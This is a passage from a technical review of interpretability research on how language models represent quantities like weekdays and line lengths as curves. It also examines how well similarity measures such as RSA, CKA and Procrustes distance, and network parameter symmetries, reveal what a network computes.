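| a − 23 | 7.45 | 6.16 | 7.05 | 2.93 |
| a ÷ 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 5.24 | 4.55 | 4.55 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 6.65 | 5.16 | 4.84 |

The helix did better than the first nine principal components for addition and subtraction, even though those components capture at least as much of the variance as any other nine dimensions. A helix fitted to the numbers in random order had no such effect. The helix did worse for multiplication and division, so the vectors probably contain structure that it misses.

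### What lies between the days

A circle through the seven days of the week also implies that the positions between days mean something. Engels and colleagues noticed that Mistral 7B placed "very early on Monday" slightly on the Sunday side of Monday, which suggested that positions between two days represent times of day.

In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) checked this with clock times in Llama-3.1-8B. The times shifted the days around the circle by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. Most of the variation in clock time lay along a direction almost perpendicular to the circle's plane. After the researchers subtracted the shifts common to all seven days, the days in about 33,000 web page excerpts formed seven clusters with little between them.

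The circular order of the days is real, but the researchers seem to have added the arcs between them. Gupta and colleagues point out that this may be specific to weekdays, since there are only seven.

### Counting characters in a line

A quantity with 150 ordered values makes a better test. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial Anthropic model, predicts line breaks in fixed-width text. The model receives tokens without their lengths, so it has to work out how many characters the current line contains, how wide the lines are and whether the next word fits. In one test prompt, the lines held up to 50 characters and the last one had reached 42. Adding a space and "aluminum" would bring it to 51, so the right prediction was a line break.

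The researchers wrapped the same prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters and recorded the activations. When they averaged the activations for each character count from 1 to 150, the averages formed a twisting curve. Six principal components held 95% of the variance, and in the first three the curve looked like a helix. A linear probe after layer 1 still predicted the number of characters so far in the line with an $R^2$ of 0.985, accounting for 98.5% of the variance in the count. A probe result like this can look like good evidence for a straight "line length" direction even when the averages follow a curve.

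Ten features from a variant of a sparse autoencoder cover this curve. One is active when the line has roughly 35 to 55 characters and another at 45 to 65, so two neighbouring features are active at most character counts. Combining the features closely reproduces the 150 averages. The ranges widen as the count grows. Dictionaries of different sizes produced similar ranges, which suggests that this division of the curve is not arbitrary.

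At the tokens that mark line breaks, the model represents the width of earlier lines along a second curve. An attention head compares two positions by multiplying their vectors by learned matrices and taking an inner product. Before this multiplication, the cosine between directions for counts and widths never exceeded about 0.25. After multiplication by one head's matrices, it reached almost 1, and each count matched a width slightly larger than itself. The head therefore attends strongly to the last line break when the current line is nearly full.

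A simplified version shows why this works for any width. Suppose widths and counts both lie on a circle, with 2 degrees per character. A width of 50 is then at 100 degrees, and a count of 45 is at 90. Rotating all the counts forward by 10 degrees moves 45 onto the width of 50 and 75 onto the width of 80.

One such head isn't enough, because its output is about the same with 5 characters left as with 17. The model has several heads that turn the curve by different amounts, and their summed output separates these cases.

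The final decision about whether to break the line is linear. Late in the model, the number of characters left and the length of the likely next word vary in perpendicular subspaces, each with only moderate curvature, so a flat boundary can separate cases where the word fits from cases where it doesn't. On real text this boundary had an AUC of 0.91, meaning that it correctly ranks a random token that precedes a line break against a random one that doesn't 91% of the time. Some of the errors arise because the model doesn't always predict the next word correctly.

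Gurnee and colleagues then deleted the character-count subspace in an early layer. This did much more damage than deleting a random subspace of the same size, but only where the next token was a line break. In the aluminum prompt, they subtracted the average activation for the true count and added the average for a different count. Doing this within the six dimensions alone was enough to change whether the model broke the line. Similar tests on the number of characters left also worked.

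They also made the mechanism fail by inserting "@@", a string that marks positions in records of code changes, into the prompt. Some of the heads that normally attend to the previous line break also attend to "@@", so the insertion drew attention away from the line break and disrupted the prediction. Most of the 180 two-character strings they tried had only a moderate effect.

### Why a linear probe can succeed on a curve

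A high $R^2$ shows that a linear probe can read the count, but not whether the counts lie on a line. For example, if 150 points are spread evenly along a semicircle and numbered from one end to the other, a linear probe that predicts each point's number from its two coordinates has an $R^2$ of 0.985, the same as the probe on Haiku. The probe's prediction depends only on a point's position along one direction, which increases roughly linearly with its number, and not on its position in other directions.

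A better test is to average the activations for each value and see how many dimensions the averages span. If they lay on a line, one principal component would hold nearly all the variance. In Haiku, it took six components to reach 95%.

This weakens part of the evidence for straight directions. The studies that Lee and colleagues tabulate include linear probes for the latitude and longitude of places, which could succeed whether the places lay on a flat surface or a curved one. The dispute is about features with three or more values, because the averages for a feature with two values, such as singular and plural, always lie on a line.

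### What a curve offers a model

One alternative to the curve that Gurnee and colleagues consider is a straight line with equal steps. Each step has to be fairly large to keep 41 distinguishable from 42 despite noise, so the vector is very long after 150 steps. The model also rescales vectors before passing them to its layers, which maps even an endless ray onto at most half a circle. A linear operation on a single number can only stretch or shift it, so comparing a count with a width would amount to multiplying them. That product keeps growing as the line of text gets longer, instead of peaking near its end.

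The other alternative is to give each count its own direction, perpendicular to all the others. This keeps the counts distinct but uses 150 dimensions for a single quantity. It also puts 42 as far from 41 as from 150, so a small error in the estimate is as bad as a large one.

A curve in six dimensions keeps the vectors of neighbouring counts similar and those of distant counts well apart, and a matrix can rotate the whole curve. One side effect is that, as the distance between two counts grows, the similarity between their vectors falls below zero and then rises again, a pattern the researchers call ringing. They reproduced it in a simulation of 100 points on a six-dimensional sphere, in which each point attracted its nearest neighbours in the sequence and repelled the rest. Fitting many ordered points into a few dimensions therefore seems to be enough to cause ringing.

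*The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley, 2025) suggests that extra dimensions also let the next layer compute more with a weighted sum. If a model stores a number $z$ on a line, a weighted sum can only rise or fall steadily with $z$. If it stores $(z, z^2)$, a weighted sum plus a constant can also give $z^2 - 6z + 9 = (z-3)^2$, which is smallest when $z$ is 3.

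### Where the curves come from

Modell and colleagues also offer a theory of what distance along a curve means. They treat a feature as a set of values with distances between them. For dates, the distance is the number of days apart, counted the shorter way around the year. They assume that each value has its own direction, that these directions change continuously, and that for nearby values the cosine depends only on the distance $d$, as some decreasing function $g(d^2)$. For two unit vectors $u$ and $v$ at a small distance, this gives

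$$\lVert u-v\rVert^2 = 2-2\cos(u,v) \approx -2g'(0)\,d^2 .$$

A small step in the feature therefore produces a step in activation space that is $\sqrt{-2g'(0)}$ times as long. A longer path consists of many small steps, so length along the curve is proportional to distance in the feature. Cosines between far-apart points don't have to follow this rule.

For dates in an embedding model from OpenAI, the distance along the curve between two dates had a correlation of 0.97 with the number of days between them. For the years from 1900 to 1999 in GPT-2 small, the order was almost perfect, but recent years were further apart. The correlation reached 0.99 when Modell and colleagues used the logarithm of the number of years before 2019, the year GPT-2 came out. On that scale, the stretch from 1990 to 1999 is nearly five times as long as the one from 1900 to 1909. They tried this scale after the ordinary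 one had failed, so the good fit is less impressive than if they had predicted it.

The theory starts by assuming that similar values have similar vectors. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues explain why they would in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026). How often two months appear near each other in text depends mainly on how many months apart they are. Simple word embedding models learn vectors whose inner products match these co-occurrence statistics, corrected for how common each word is.

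For example, suppose the corrected score is 1 for a season with itself, 0.5 for neighbouring seasons and 0 for opposite ones. Subtracting the average, 0.5, leaves 0.5, 0 and −0.5. These are the inner products of the vectors (0.71, 0), (0, 0.71), (−0.71, 0) and (0, −0.71), which place the four seasons evenly around a circle.

In general, symmetry of this kind produces waves. If $x$ is the time of year, scaled to run from −1 to 1, and co-occurrence falls off exponentially with distance at a rate set by $\sigma$, then the embedding is proportional to

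$$\big(a_1\cos \pi x,\ a_1\sin \pi x,\ a_2\cos 2\pi x,\ a_2\sin 2\pi x,\ \dots\big),\qquad a_n=\sqrt{\frac{2\sigma}{1+\sigma^2\pi^2n^2}} .$$

The first pair is the largest and gives the circle, and the later pairs add ripples. Years don't wrap around, so they form an open curve. These predictions closely match word embeddings trained on Wikipedia and the internal activations of language models. The theory also explains why linear probes do so well, since a weighted sum of enough waves can approximate the straight line $f(x)=x$.

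When Karkada and colleagues deleted all the statistics on months appearing together, the months' embeddings still formed a circle. Many other words are seasonal. For example, "ski" appears more often near "December" than near "August". A handful of such words was enough to recover the order of the months.

Nava and Wyart, whose work on hierarchies reached a similar conclusion, are among the paper's co-authors. The proofs apply to word embeddings and not to transformers, which also adjust their vectors to context. But simple word embeddings have the circle even though they perform no calendar arithmetic, so finding one in a language model is not evidence that the model calculates with it.

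### How sparse autoencoders break up a curve

The training penalty on the sum of the strengths leads sparse autoencoders to break up curves. Suppose a dictionary has two perpendicular directions, at 0 and 90 degrees. To reconstruct the point at 45 degrees on a circle of radius 1, it needs both at strength 0.71, a total of 1.41. A third direction at 45 degrees could reconstruct the point alone, with a strength of 1. Training therefore favours adding more directions around the circle, each active over a short stretch.

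*The World Inside Neural Networks*, by the interpretability company Goodfire, describes a curve that orders words by how well they rhyme with "-ore". "Door" is at one end, "car" is further along and "wire" is at the other end. The 23 sparse autoencoder features that reconstruct this curve have automatically generated labels such as words beginning with "Port", the token "Horde" in games, the names of parties in legal opinions, and the sides of triangles. Someone reading these labels one at a time would not guess that the features relate to rhyme.

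Bhalla and colleagues, most of them also at Goodfire, tested five kinds of sparse autoencoder on Llama-3.1-8B. All five needed far more features to reconstruct a curve well than the curve had dimensions. Among the features for calendar years, some responded to the last digit, and so became active once every ten years, while others responded to the decade. The team then tried to sort features for colours, days and temperatures back into their groups. Statistics on which features were active together separated the groups, but cosines between directions, which Engels and colleagues had used in their search, did not. Bhalla and colleagues still consider such regrouping a workaround.

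The features can still be useful. Gurnee and colleagues first tried to understand line breaking with probes and interventions alone and made little progress. They had not realised, for instance, that the model stored the line width only at the line breaks. They later found the curves with the help of the features.

### Whether a circle is still linear

Defenders of the linear hypothesis can reply that a circle lies in a plane. Two linear probes can read a position on it, and the model can add it to other features in the residual stream as before. Engels and colleagues agree, and accept that their circles are linear in this sense. They propose that an activation is a sum of features that can each have several dimensions,

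$$h=\sum_i V_i f_i ,$$

where $f_i$ is a short list of numbers, such as a position on a circle, and the matrix $V_i$ places it in its own subspace, nearly perpendicular to the others. If every $f_i$ is a single number, this is the ordinary linear hypothesis. The circles therefore refute the strong form without refuting the idea that activations are sums.

I think this reply is correct, but it costs the hypothesis something.

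Any 150 points fit in a flat space of at most 149 dimensions, so saying that a feature lies in a subspace means little unless the subspace is small, as with the six dimensions in Haiku. Knowing the subspace also doesn't tell you how to change the feature's value. Adding the same vector always has the same effect on a straight line, but on a circle of seven evenly spaced days, the steps from Monday to Tuesday and from Tuesday to Wednesday point 51 degrees apart, so no single vector moves every day to the next. Some researchers therefore steer along the curve instead of adding a fixed vector.

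Researchers don't yet know how many features need several dimensions. Engels and colleagues found only a few that they could interpret, and could not tell whether others don't exist or their method missed them. The open models named in these studies have at most about 8 billion weights.

Most of the examples are quantities whose order researchers knew in advance, so they could sort the activations by day or by count and look for a shape. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that this is the easy case, and that the approach takes a lot of researchers' time and becomes difficult for more complex concepts. Modell and colleagues mention emotions, for which it is hard to say how far apart any two should be. Automated searches have found a few unexpected shapes, including the rhymes and a curve for how uncertain a scientific measurement is. But even in the line-breaking study, the researchers found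 no curve for the more semantic steps, such as choosing the word "aluminum", and described those with separate features.

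## The view that only similarities between inputs should be compared

A direction or curve found in one model is defined in that model's coordinates, which are unrelated to any other model's. For example, researchers cannot use the coordinates of the six-dimensional curve for character counts in Claude 3.5 Haiku to find that curve in another model.

Flexible methods avoid the problem by comparing only the networks' tables of similarities between inputs, the approach neuroscientists set out in *Representational similarity analysis* (2008).

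Ku and colleagues point out that outsiders can study only the behavior of many leading models, because the companies that made them don't release the weights. Without the weights, researchers can't train a probe on a model, but they can still ask it how similar two things are.

### Four measures

Let $X$ be a table of the first network's activations, with one row for each of $n$ inputs and one column for each coordinate. Let $Y$ be the corresponding table for the second network, with the same inputs in the same order but possibly a different number of columns.

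Representational similarity analysis (RSA) computes the distance between every pair of inputs in each network and correlates the two sets of distances:

$$\text{RSA}(X,Y)=\text{corr}_{\,i<j}\big(\lVert x_i-x_j\rVert,\ \lVert y_i-y_j\rVert\big).$$

For 1,000 sentences, the correlation between two tables of distances covers 499,500 pairs. *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* (Nili, Wingfield and colleagues, 2014) describes the table of distances as a summary of which distinctions a system emphasises or plays down. Analysts can choose the kind of distance and the kind of correlation. Many choose Spearman's rank correlation, which uses only the order of the pairs from closest to farthest and ignores the sizes of the distances.

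Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced linear centred kernel alignment (CKA) as a measure for neural networks. After subtracting each column's average,

$$\text{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\lVert Y^\top X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F},$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The formula seems to compare coordinates, but its numerator equals $\text{tr}(XX^\top YY^\top)$, which multiplies the two networks' tables of inner products between inputs entry by entry and adds up the results. Shifting, rotating or uniformly enlarging either space leaves the score unchanged, while stretching it in one direction generally does not. Kornblith and colleagues trained networks from different random starting weights and with different widths, and found that CKA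 could tell which layer of one corresponded to which layer of another. The earlier measures they tried could not.

Procrustes distance is the gap that remains after rotating or reflecting one set of points onto the other as closely as possible:

$$\mathcal{P}(X,Y)=\min_{R}\ \lVert X-YR\rVert_F .$$

If one network is narrower, analysts can add columns of zeros until the widths match, as Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024) describe in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*. Centring the points and scaling them to the same overall size beforehand removes differences in position and size. A perfect match has a Procrustes distance of zero but scores 1 on the other three measures. Of the four, only Procrustes yields a map between the spaces, the rotation $R$.

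Mutual nearest-neighbour overlap keeps the least information. If $N_k^X(i)$ is the set of the $k$ inputs closest to input $i$ in the first network, then

$$m_k(X,Y)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\frac{|N_k^X(i)\cap N_k^Y(i)|}{k}.$$

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) stresses that this score depends only on which inputs are neighbours, so their distances need not agree. The paper it examines, *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), preferred overlap to CKA partly for that reason. CKA also counts how similarly two models separate unrelated things, such as an orange and Bill Gates, and the 2024 paper doubts that this matters.

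### Same neighbours, different distances

Suppose network A places four inputs at 0, 1, 3 and 7 on a line. Network B cubes those positions, giving 0, 1, 27 and 343. Network C keeps A's positions but moves the second input from 1 to 1.6.

| Measure | A and B | A and C |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap at one neighbour | 1 | 0.75 |
| RSA with rank correlation | 1 | 0.94 |
| Linear CKA | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| Procrustes distance, after centring and scaling to length 1 | 0.34 | 0.09 |

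In both A and B, the first two inputs are each other's nearest neighbours, the third is closest to the second and the fourth is closest to the third, so the overlap is 1. The six distances are in the same order in both networks, so the rank correlation is also 1.

CKA depends on proportions. Subtracting the averages turns A into (−2.75, −1.75, 0.25, 4.25) and B into (−92.75, −91.75, −65.75, 250.25), and

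$$\text{CKA}=\frac{1462.75^2}{28.75\times 83968.75}\approx 0.89 .$$

With a single coordinate per network, CKA here is the square of the ordinary correlation. The score is below 1 because the gap between the third and fourth inputs takes up 57% of the line in A and 92% in B, so in B the first three inputs are clumped together and the fourth is an outlier. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that changing all distances while preserving their order leaves every set of neighbours intact but can lower CKA.

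Network C shows the reverse. Its small shift brings the second input closer to the third than to the first, which changes one nearest neighbour out of four but hardly affects the overall proportions. B matches A better by nearest-neighbour overlap, but C matches A better by CKA. Anyone who reports that two models have similar geometry therefore has to say which measure they used.

Shi and colleagues arrange such measures by strength. If two networks have exactly the same distances, they must have the same order of distances, and if they have the same order, they must have the same neighbours. Neither implication holds in reverse. Both also require an exact match, since A and C have nearly the same distances but still differ in a neighbour.

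### Geometry from answers alone

The colour wheel and the pitch helix described earlier came from Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*. They gave GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 pairs of items as text, such as two colour codes, with three example ratings from people, and asked the models to rate each pair's similarity from 0 to 1. They averaged ten ratings per pair.

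For 25 tones spanning two octaves, GPT-4's similarity ratings had a correlation of 0.92 with people's, about as high as the agreement between two halves of the human raters (0.90). The ratings fell as tones moved further apart but jumped at exactly 12 semitones, or one octave. Because of that jump, multidimensional scaling placed the tones on a helix. The best correlations for other senses and sounds were 0.89 for colours, but only 0.54 for tastes and 0.42 for the timbres of instruments.

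These ratings are less clear evidence about a model's activations. When the researchers asked GPT-4 to explain its ratings, it mentioned octaves and hues, which people write about a great deal. A model might be able to produce a colour wheel from what it has read about colour, without arranging its activations in a wheel. Answers can also reflect training in what to say. Ku and colleagues describe an experiment in which GPT-4 answered cautiously when asked directly whether women are poor at management, but often paired "Julia" with home and wedding and "Ben" with office and salary in a word-association task.

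Numbers make a better case for the method, because the ratings revealed an undesirable pattern in the models' answers. Marjieh, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025), in *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?*, asked six models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3, to rate the similarity of every pair of whole numbers from 0 to 999. They then tried to predict the ratings from two distances. One was numerical distance on a logarithmic scale, which puts 10 and 20 further apart than 510 and 520. The other was edit distance, the fewest digits you have to insert, delete or replace to turn one number into the other. By edit distance, 199 is three steps from 200, while 100 is only one step from 900.

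| How the prompt presented the numbers | Numerical distance alone | Edit distance alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| No indication | 0.61 | 0.21 | 0.73 |
| As integers | 0.65 | 0.16 | 0.72 |
| As strings of characters | 0.41 | 0.31 | 0.62 |

The entries are the average share of the variation in the ratings that each distance accounts for. Telling the models that they were looking at integers weakened the influence of spelling but didn't remove it. The mixture also led models into mistakes when the researchers asked which of two concentrations was closer to a target, choosing the numbers so that the one spelled more like the target was the wrong answer. With a target of 331, for example, 357 is numerically closer than 231, but 231 differs by only one digit.

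Linear probes also recovered both distances from the activations of Llama-3.1-8B, so the mixture is not confined to how the model words its answers. No one outside the companies can run that check on the closed models. The researchers averaged the ratings for the two orders of each pair, which removes any asymmetry of the kind Tversky found in people's judgments about North Korea and China.

### The price of assuming less

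Suppose two models have a CKA of 0.95 on a set of sentences. Researchers can't tell from the score which concept the models share or which component computes it, and the score gives them no vector to add or subtract. They therefore can't use it to predict the effect of an intervention, whereas the researchers who found the weekday circle could move a day along it and see whether the answer changed.

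The score also depends on the choice of inputs. If half the sentences are French and half English, two models could score highly just because both separate the languages. In *A Better Metric Will Not Save You*, Khaous and Wisniewski (2026) measured how much this choice matters in a case where they knew the right arrangement in advance. Vowels have well-documented positions on a plane whose axes are the two lowest resonances of the vocal tract. They used RSA to compare these positions with 27 representations of recorded speech in 15 languages.

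Trained speech and audio models typically scored 0.90, while simple spectral features, which involve no learning, scored 0.85. Replacing some vowels with others, while keeping the number fixed, changed the gap between the two groups by 0.146 on average, more than two and a half times the gap itself. Untrained networks with random weights scored 0.50, and a vision model that had never processed speech scored 0.33, so a middling score is not evidence that two systems have learned the same thing. Rankings of models stayed stable across different choices of vowels and recordings, but rankings of languages did not.

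Similarity tables also don't show how a network uses its vectors, and Sweeney (2026) proves a version of this in *The Geometry of Updates*. For example, two tasks might use the same texts and the same network up to the last layer, but one classifies reviews as positive or negative and the other classifies them as long or short. The activations are identical, so comparing the two tasks with RSA or CKA must give the same score as comparing either task with itself.

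The training updates to the last layer are nonetheless completely different. For one example, the update is the activation vector $a$ multiplied by an error vector $e$, which is the predicted probabilities minus the right answer. The inner product of two updates is therefore

$$(a\cdot a')\,(e\cdot e').$$

If each task uses only its own two labels and the model gives each a 50% chance, the errors might be (−0.5, 0.5, 0, 0) for the first task and (0, 0, −0.5, 0.5) for the second. Their inner product is zero, so the updates are perpendicular however similar the activations are.

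The proof is almost trivial, since no function can give two outputs for one input, but it covers every possible score that uses activations alone. The failure also occurs in practice. In one experiment, Sweeney kept the prompt fixed, varied only the answer words, and tried to predict which other task would be the best source of fine-tuning for a given task. Activation similarity identified the best source 20% of the time, no better than chance, while a measure that included the errors identified it 66.7% of the time. But activation similarity was competitive when the tasks were ordinary texts from 100 domains. The result also applies only to the output layer and how training would change it.

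### Same distances, different neurons

Rotating a space preserves all distances between points but can change which inputs each neuron responds to. Suppose a two-neuron network gives (1, 0) for a cat and (0, 1) for a dog, so each neuron responds to one animal. After a 45-degree rotation, the vectors are (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71), and both neurons respond to both animals. RSA, CKA, Procrustes distance and neighbour overlap all treat the two versions as identical.

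In *Geometric Stability*, Raju (2026) measured how well distances computed from a random half of the coordinates agree with those computed from the other half. Rotating one representation onto its principal components reduced this agreement from 0.903 to nearly zero, while CKA between the original and rotated versions stayed at 1.

Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*, distinguish between what someone can decode from a group of neurons and how the neurons encode it. To study encoding, they treat each neuron, rather than each input, as a point, with its responses to all the inputs as coordinates. They trained small networks to recognise handwritten digits, some in the ordinary way and some with an extra penalty that pushed neurons into groups that each specialised in one digit. Both kinds got about 98.5% of the digits right.

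| Similarity to ordinarily trained networks | Ordinary training | Specialised neurons |
|---|---|---|
| RSA | 0.958 | 0.961 |
| CKA | 0.976 | 0.976 |
| Procrustes, as a score where 1 is a match | 0.950 | 0.941 |
| Arrangement of the neurons | 0.958 | 0.502 |

Across 20 training runs of each kind of network, the differences in the first three rows were not statistically significant. The networks still behaved differently on heavily blurred digits, where the ordinary ones got 31.8% right and the specialised ones 28.2%. The specialised networks also relied on more separate sets of neurons for different digits.

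It's unclear how much this matters for large language models. The difference in accuracy is small, and the researchers had to train it in deliberately. Since nothing in the residual stream singles out individual coordinates, a difference that is only a rotation of that stream may mean little. The objection is stronger inside an MLP, where a nonlinear step acts on each neuron separately.

### What defenders reply

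The main defence is that arrangement and function are more closely related than the critics suggest. Harvey and colleagues show that CKA measures how well two networks agree when someone reads information out of them linearly. Give each input a target number, such as how favourable a review is, and collect the numbers in a vector $z$. For each network, find the weights that best match the targets, with a penalty on large weights. Up to a constant, the best weights for the first network are $X^\top z$, so its readout is $XX^\top z$, and the second network's is $YY^\top z$. The inner product of the two readouts, averaged over random targets that are uncorrelated and have equal variance, is

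$$\mathbb{E}\big[z^\top XX^\top YY^\top z\big]=\text{tr}(XX^\top YY^\top).$$

This is the numerator of CKA, and dividing by each network's agreement with itself gives the full formula. A CKA near 1 means that linear readouts trained on either network would produce similar outputs for a typical target. A small Procrustes distance between suitably normalised representations also guarantees similar readouts, but the converse doesn't always hold.

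This answers the complaint that such scores have no connection to function, but it does not refute Sweeney's result. The average is over random targets, nearly all of them meaningless, while a model uses its activations for particular purposes. The penalty on large weights also favours directions along which activations vary a lot, and these can dominate the score. When Raju deleted only the direction of greatest variation from a set of representations, their CKA with the originals fell to 0.27. If a model relied mainly on directions with less variation, CKA could miss both the similarities and the differences that matter to how it functions.

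*Contravariance Theory* (2026) offers a different defence. It accepts that differences irrelevant to the task affect RSA and CKA, but argues that researchers can correct for them and recover a core geometry that the task constrains. This requires separating relevant differences from irrelevant ones, which is easier for a model that recognises digits than for one that people use for almost anything.

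Defenders can also say that RSA and CKA were never meant to prove a shared mechanism. Bertram and colleagues largely agree. They accept that the measures are informative about what can be read out of a population of neurons for a given set of inputs, and object only when people treat a high score as proof of a shared mechanism. Researchers can still use a score to decide where to look. For example, someone who has found a circle in one layer of a small model could use CKA to find the most similar layer of a much larger one, then look for the circle there and test it by intervention.

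## The view that a network's function does not fix its geometry

Activations affect a network's output only through the weights applied to them. If one layer stretches its activations and the next layer's weights shrink to compensate, the output stays the same but the distances between activations change. Some researchers conclude that a network's internal geometry can be weak evidence about what the network computes. Their objection applies to similarity tables as well as to directions and curves, and it is stronger for networks with more units than their task requires.

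### One function, many layouts

Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, worked this out for about the simplest network that has a hidden layer. It multiplies the input by one matrix and the result by another, with no nonlinear step:

$$\hat y = W_2 W_1 x .$$

The hidden activations are $W_1x$. For any invertible matrix $Q$, replacing $W_1$ with $QW_1$ and $W_2$ with $W_2Q^{-1}$ changes these activations to $QW_1x$ but leaves the product $W_2W_1$ unchanged. At a language model's last layer, the same kind of transformation left the softmax output unchanged but changed the angle between the gender and French directions.

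Suppose a network copies two numbers from its input to its output, and both weight matrices start as the identity. Multiplying the second hidden unit's activation by 3 and dividing its outgoing weight by 3 changes the distances between hidden activations but leaves the output the same.

| Pair of inputs | Distance before | Distance after |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 1.41 | 3.16 |
| (1, 0) and (1, 1) | 1 | 3 |
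| (0, 1) and (1, 1) | 1 | 1 |

The input (1, 1) starts out equally far from the other two inputs and ends up three times as far from one as from the other, while the network's outputs stay the same.

A hidden layer can also carry information that the task doesn't need, as long as $W_2$ gives it zero weight or cancels it. Braun and colleagues derived formulas for every pair of matrices that fits a task as well as possible, and found that these freedoms together allow almost any arrangement of the hidden activations. They illustrated this with a network that maps items to their places in a hierarchy, arranging its hidden activations in the shape of an elephant without changing its outputs. Conversely, changing only $W_2$ changes the function but leaves the hidden activations the same.

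They then let networks drift randomly among equally good solutions. The RSA score between two networks rose and fell unpredictably, even when both kept computing the same function.

The geometry of a nonlinear network's activations can also change, within limits, without changing its predictions. Braun and colleagues trained a network with 1,024 hidden neurons to recognise handwritten digits, then reshaped its activations for 1,024 images into a picture of two elephants. The predicted digit stayed the same for every image in the training set, although the exact outputs could change.

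### Adding, duplicating and scaling neurons

Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, gave a much fuller account of the nonlinear case, and required the function to stay exactly the same for every possible input. They studied networks with one hidden layer,

$$f(x)=\sum_j a_j\,\sigma(w_j\cdot x+b_j),$$

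where neuron $j$ has incoming weights $w_j$, a bias $b_j$ and readout weights $a_j$. Their main results cover ReLU, the function $\sigma$ that sets negative numbers to zero, and others for which doubling a positive or negative input doubles the output.

A network's weights can change in many ways without altering its function, but Theiss and colleagues prove that all the changes they consider affect the hidden activations through three operations and their inverses. Adding inserts neurons whose readout weights are zero or whose effects on the output cancel. Duplicating copies a neuron and divides its readout weights among the copies. Scaling multiplies a neuron's incoming weights and bias by a factor and divides its readout weights by the same factor.

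By their definition, a network is overparameterised if changes of this kind can turn it into a network with fewer hidden neurons, and irreducible otherwise. The definition does not depend on the number of training examples. A single MLP inside a language model would count as overparameterised if it had even one idle or duplicated neuron.

To see what the operations do to the similarity matrix, let $v_j$ be the list of neuron $j$'s responses to the test inputs, and let $H$ be the table with these lists as rows. The matrix of inner products between inputs is then a sum with one term per neuron, $H^\top H=\sum_j v_jv_j^\top$. Collecting the neurons that respond in the same way, up to scale, gives

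$$H^\top H=\underbrace{\sum_\ell \gamma_\ell\, f_\ell f_\ell^\top}_{\text{essential}}+\underbrace{\sum_k \gamma'_k\, u_k u_k^\top}_{\text{auxiliary}} .$$

The essential part comes from neurons the network needs to compute its function. A ReLU neuron switches on at a boundary, and the function bends there unless other neurons cancel the bend. Wherever a bend remains, every version of the network needs at least one neuron with that boundary. The auxiliary part comes from neurons whose bends cancel or have no effect on the output. Scaling can give the weights $\gamma$ and $\gamma'$ any positive values, so the auxiliary part can be much larger than the essential part.

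### Two ways to solve XOR

Theiss and colleagues illustrate this with XOR, a task with two inputs that are each −1 or 1, in which the network has to report whether they differ. They trained 1,000 networks with two hidden ReLU neurons from random starting weights. Of these, 296 reached almost zero error, and they fell into two families. In 140 of them the output depended essentially on $x_2-x_1$, and in the other 156 on $x_1+x_2$. The simplest member of each family is

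$$f_{\text{diagonal}}=\frac{|x_2-x_1|-1}{\sqrt2},\qquad f_{\text{anti-diagonal}}=\frac{1-|x_1+x_2|}{\sqrt2}.$$

Both networks output 0.71 when the inputs differ and −0.71 when they match. Each uses one neuron for the positive side of the absolute value and another for the negative side. They compute different functions, since at (0, 0), which is not part of the task, one outputs −0.71 and the other 0.71.

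We can add copies of the anti-diagonal network's two hidden neurons to the diagonal network, with their incoming weights multiplied by 10 and their readout weights set to zero.

| | Diagonal | Anti-diagonal | Diagonal with two idle neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from (−1, −1) to (1, 1) | 0 | 2 | 20 |
| Distance from (−1, 1) to (1, −1) | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Distance between any other two inputs | 1.41 | 1.41 | 14.2 |
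| Correlation with the anti-diagonal distances | −0.79 | 1 | 0.999 |

The enlarged network computes the same function as the diagonal network, but its geometry is nearly the same as the anti-diagonal network's. Theiss and colleagues show the same effect with inner products instead of distances. In their examples, similarity matrices are nearly uncorrelated between networks with identical functions and highly correlated between networks with different functions.

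### How far the geometry can move

Their general results concern the correlation $\rho$ between a network's similarity matrix and some fixed reference, leaving out each input's similarity to itself. The reference could come from another network or from brain recordings. Take all networks with $N$ hidden neurons that the operations can turn into one another, so that they all compute the same function, and let $\Delta_N$ be the gap between the highest and lowest correlations they can approach. Let $\Delta_\infty$ be the same gap with no limit on width. Theiss and colleagues prove that

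$$\Delta_{N+1}>\Delta_N \quad\text{whenever}\quad \Delta_N<\Delta_\infty ,$$

so each extra neuron widens the range until it reaches its maximum, which happens at a finite width. The final range depends on the activation function, the test inputs and the reference, but not on what the network computes.

How wide the range gets depends on the test inputs. They are affinely independent if none of them is a weighted average of the others, where the weights sum to 1 and may be negative. With $P$ such inputs, the range runs all the way from −1 to 1 for any reference whatever. If $N^\star$ is the width of the smallest version of the network, this happens at the latest when

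$$N = N^\star+\frac{P(P-1)}{2}-1 .$$

For 10 inputs, that is 44 neurons more than the minimum. The proof relies on the fact that for any two affinely independent inputs, some ReLU neuron responds equally to both and not at all to the rest. Adding it as an idle neuron raises the similarity of that pair alone. Ten inputs have 45 pairs, but only 44 count because a correlation ignores any constant added to all pairs. The idle neurons' responses must then outweigh the essential part, which never disappears, so the correlation can come arbitrarily close to 1 or −1 but may not reach it.

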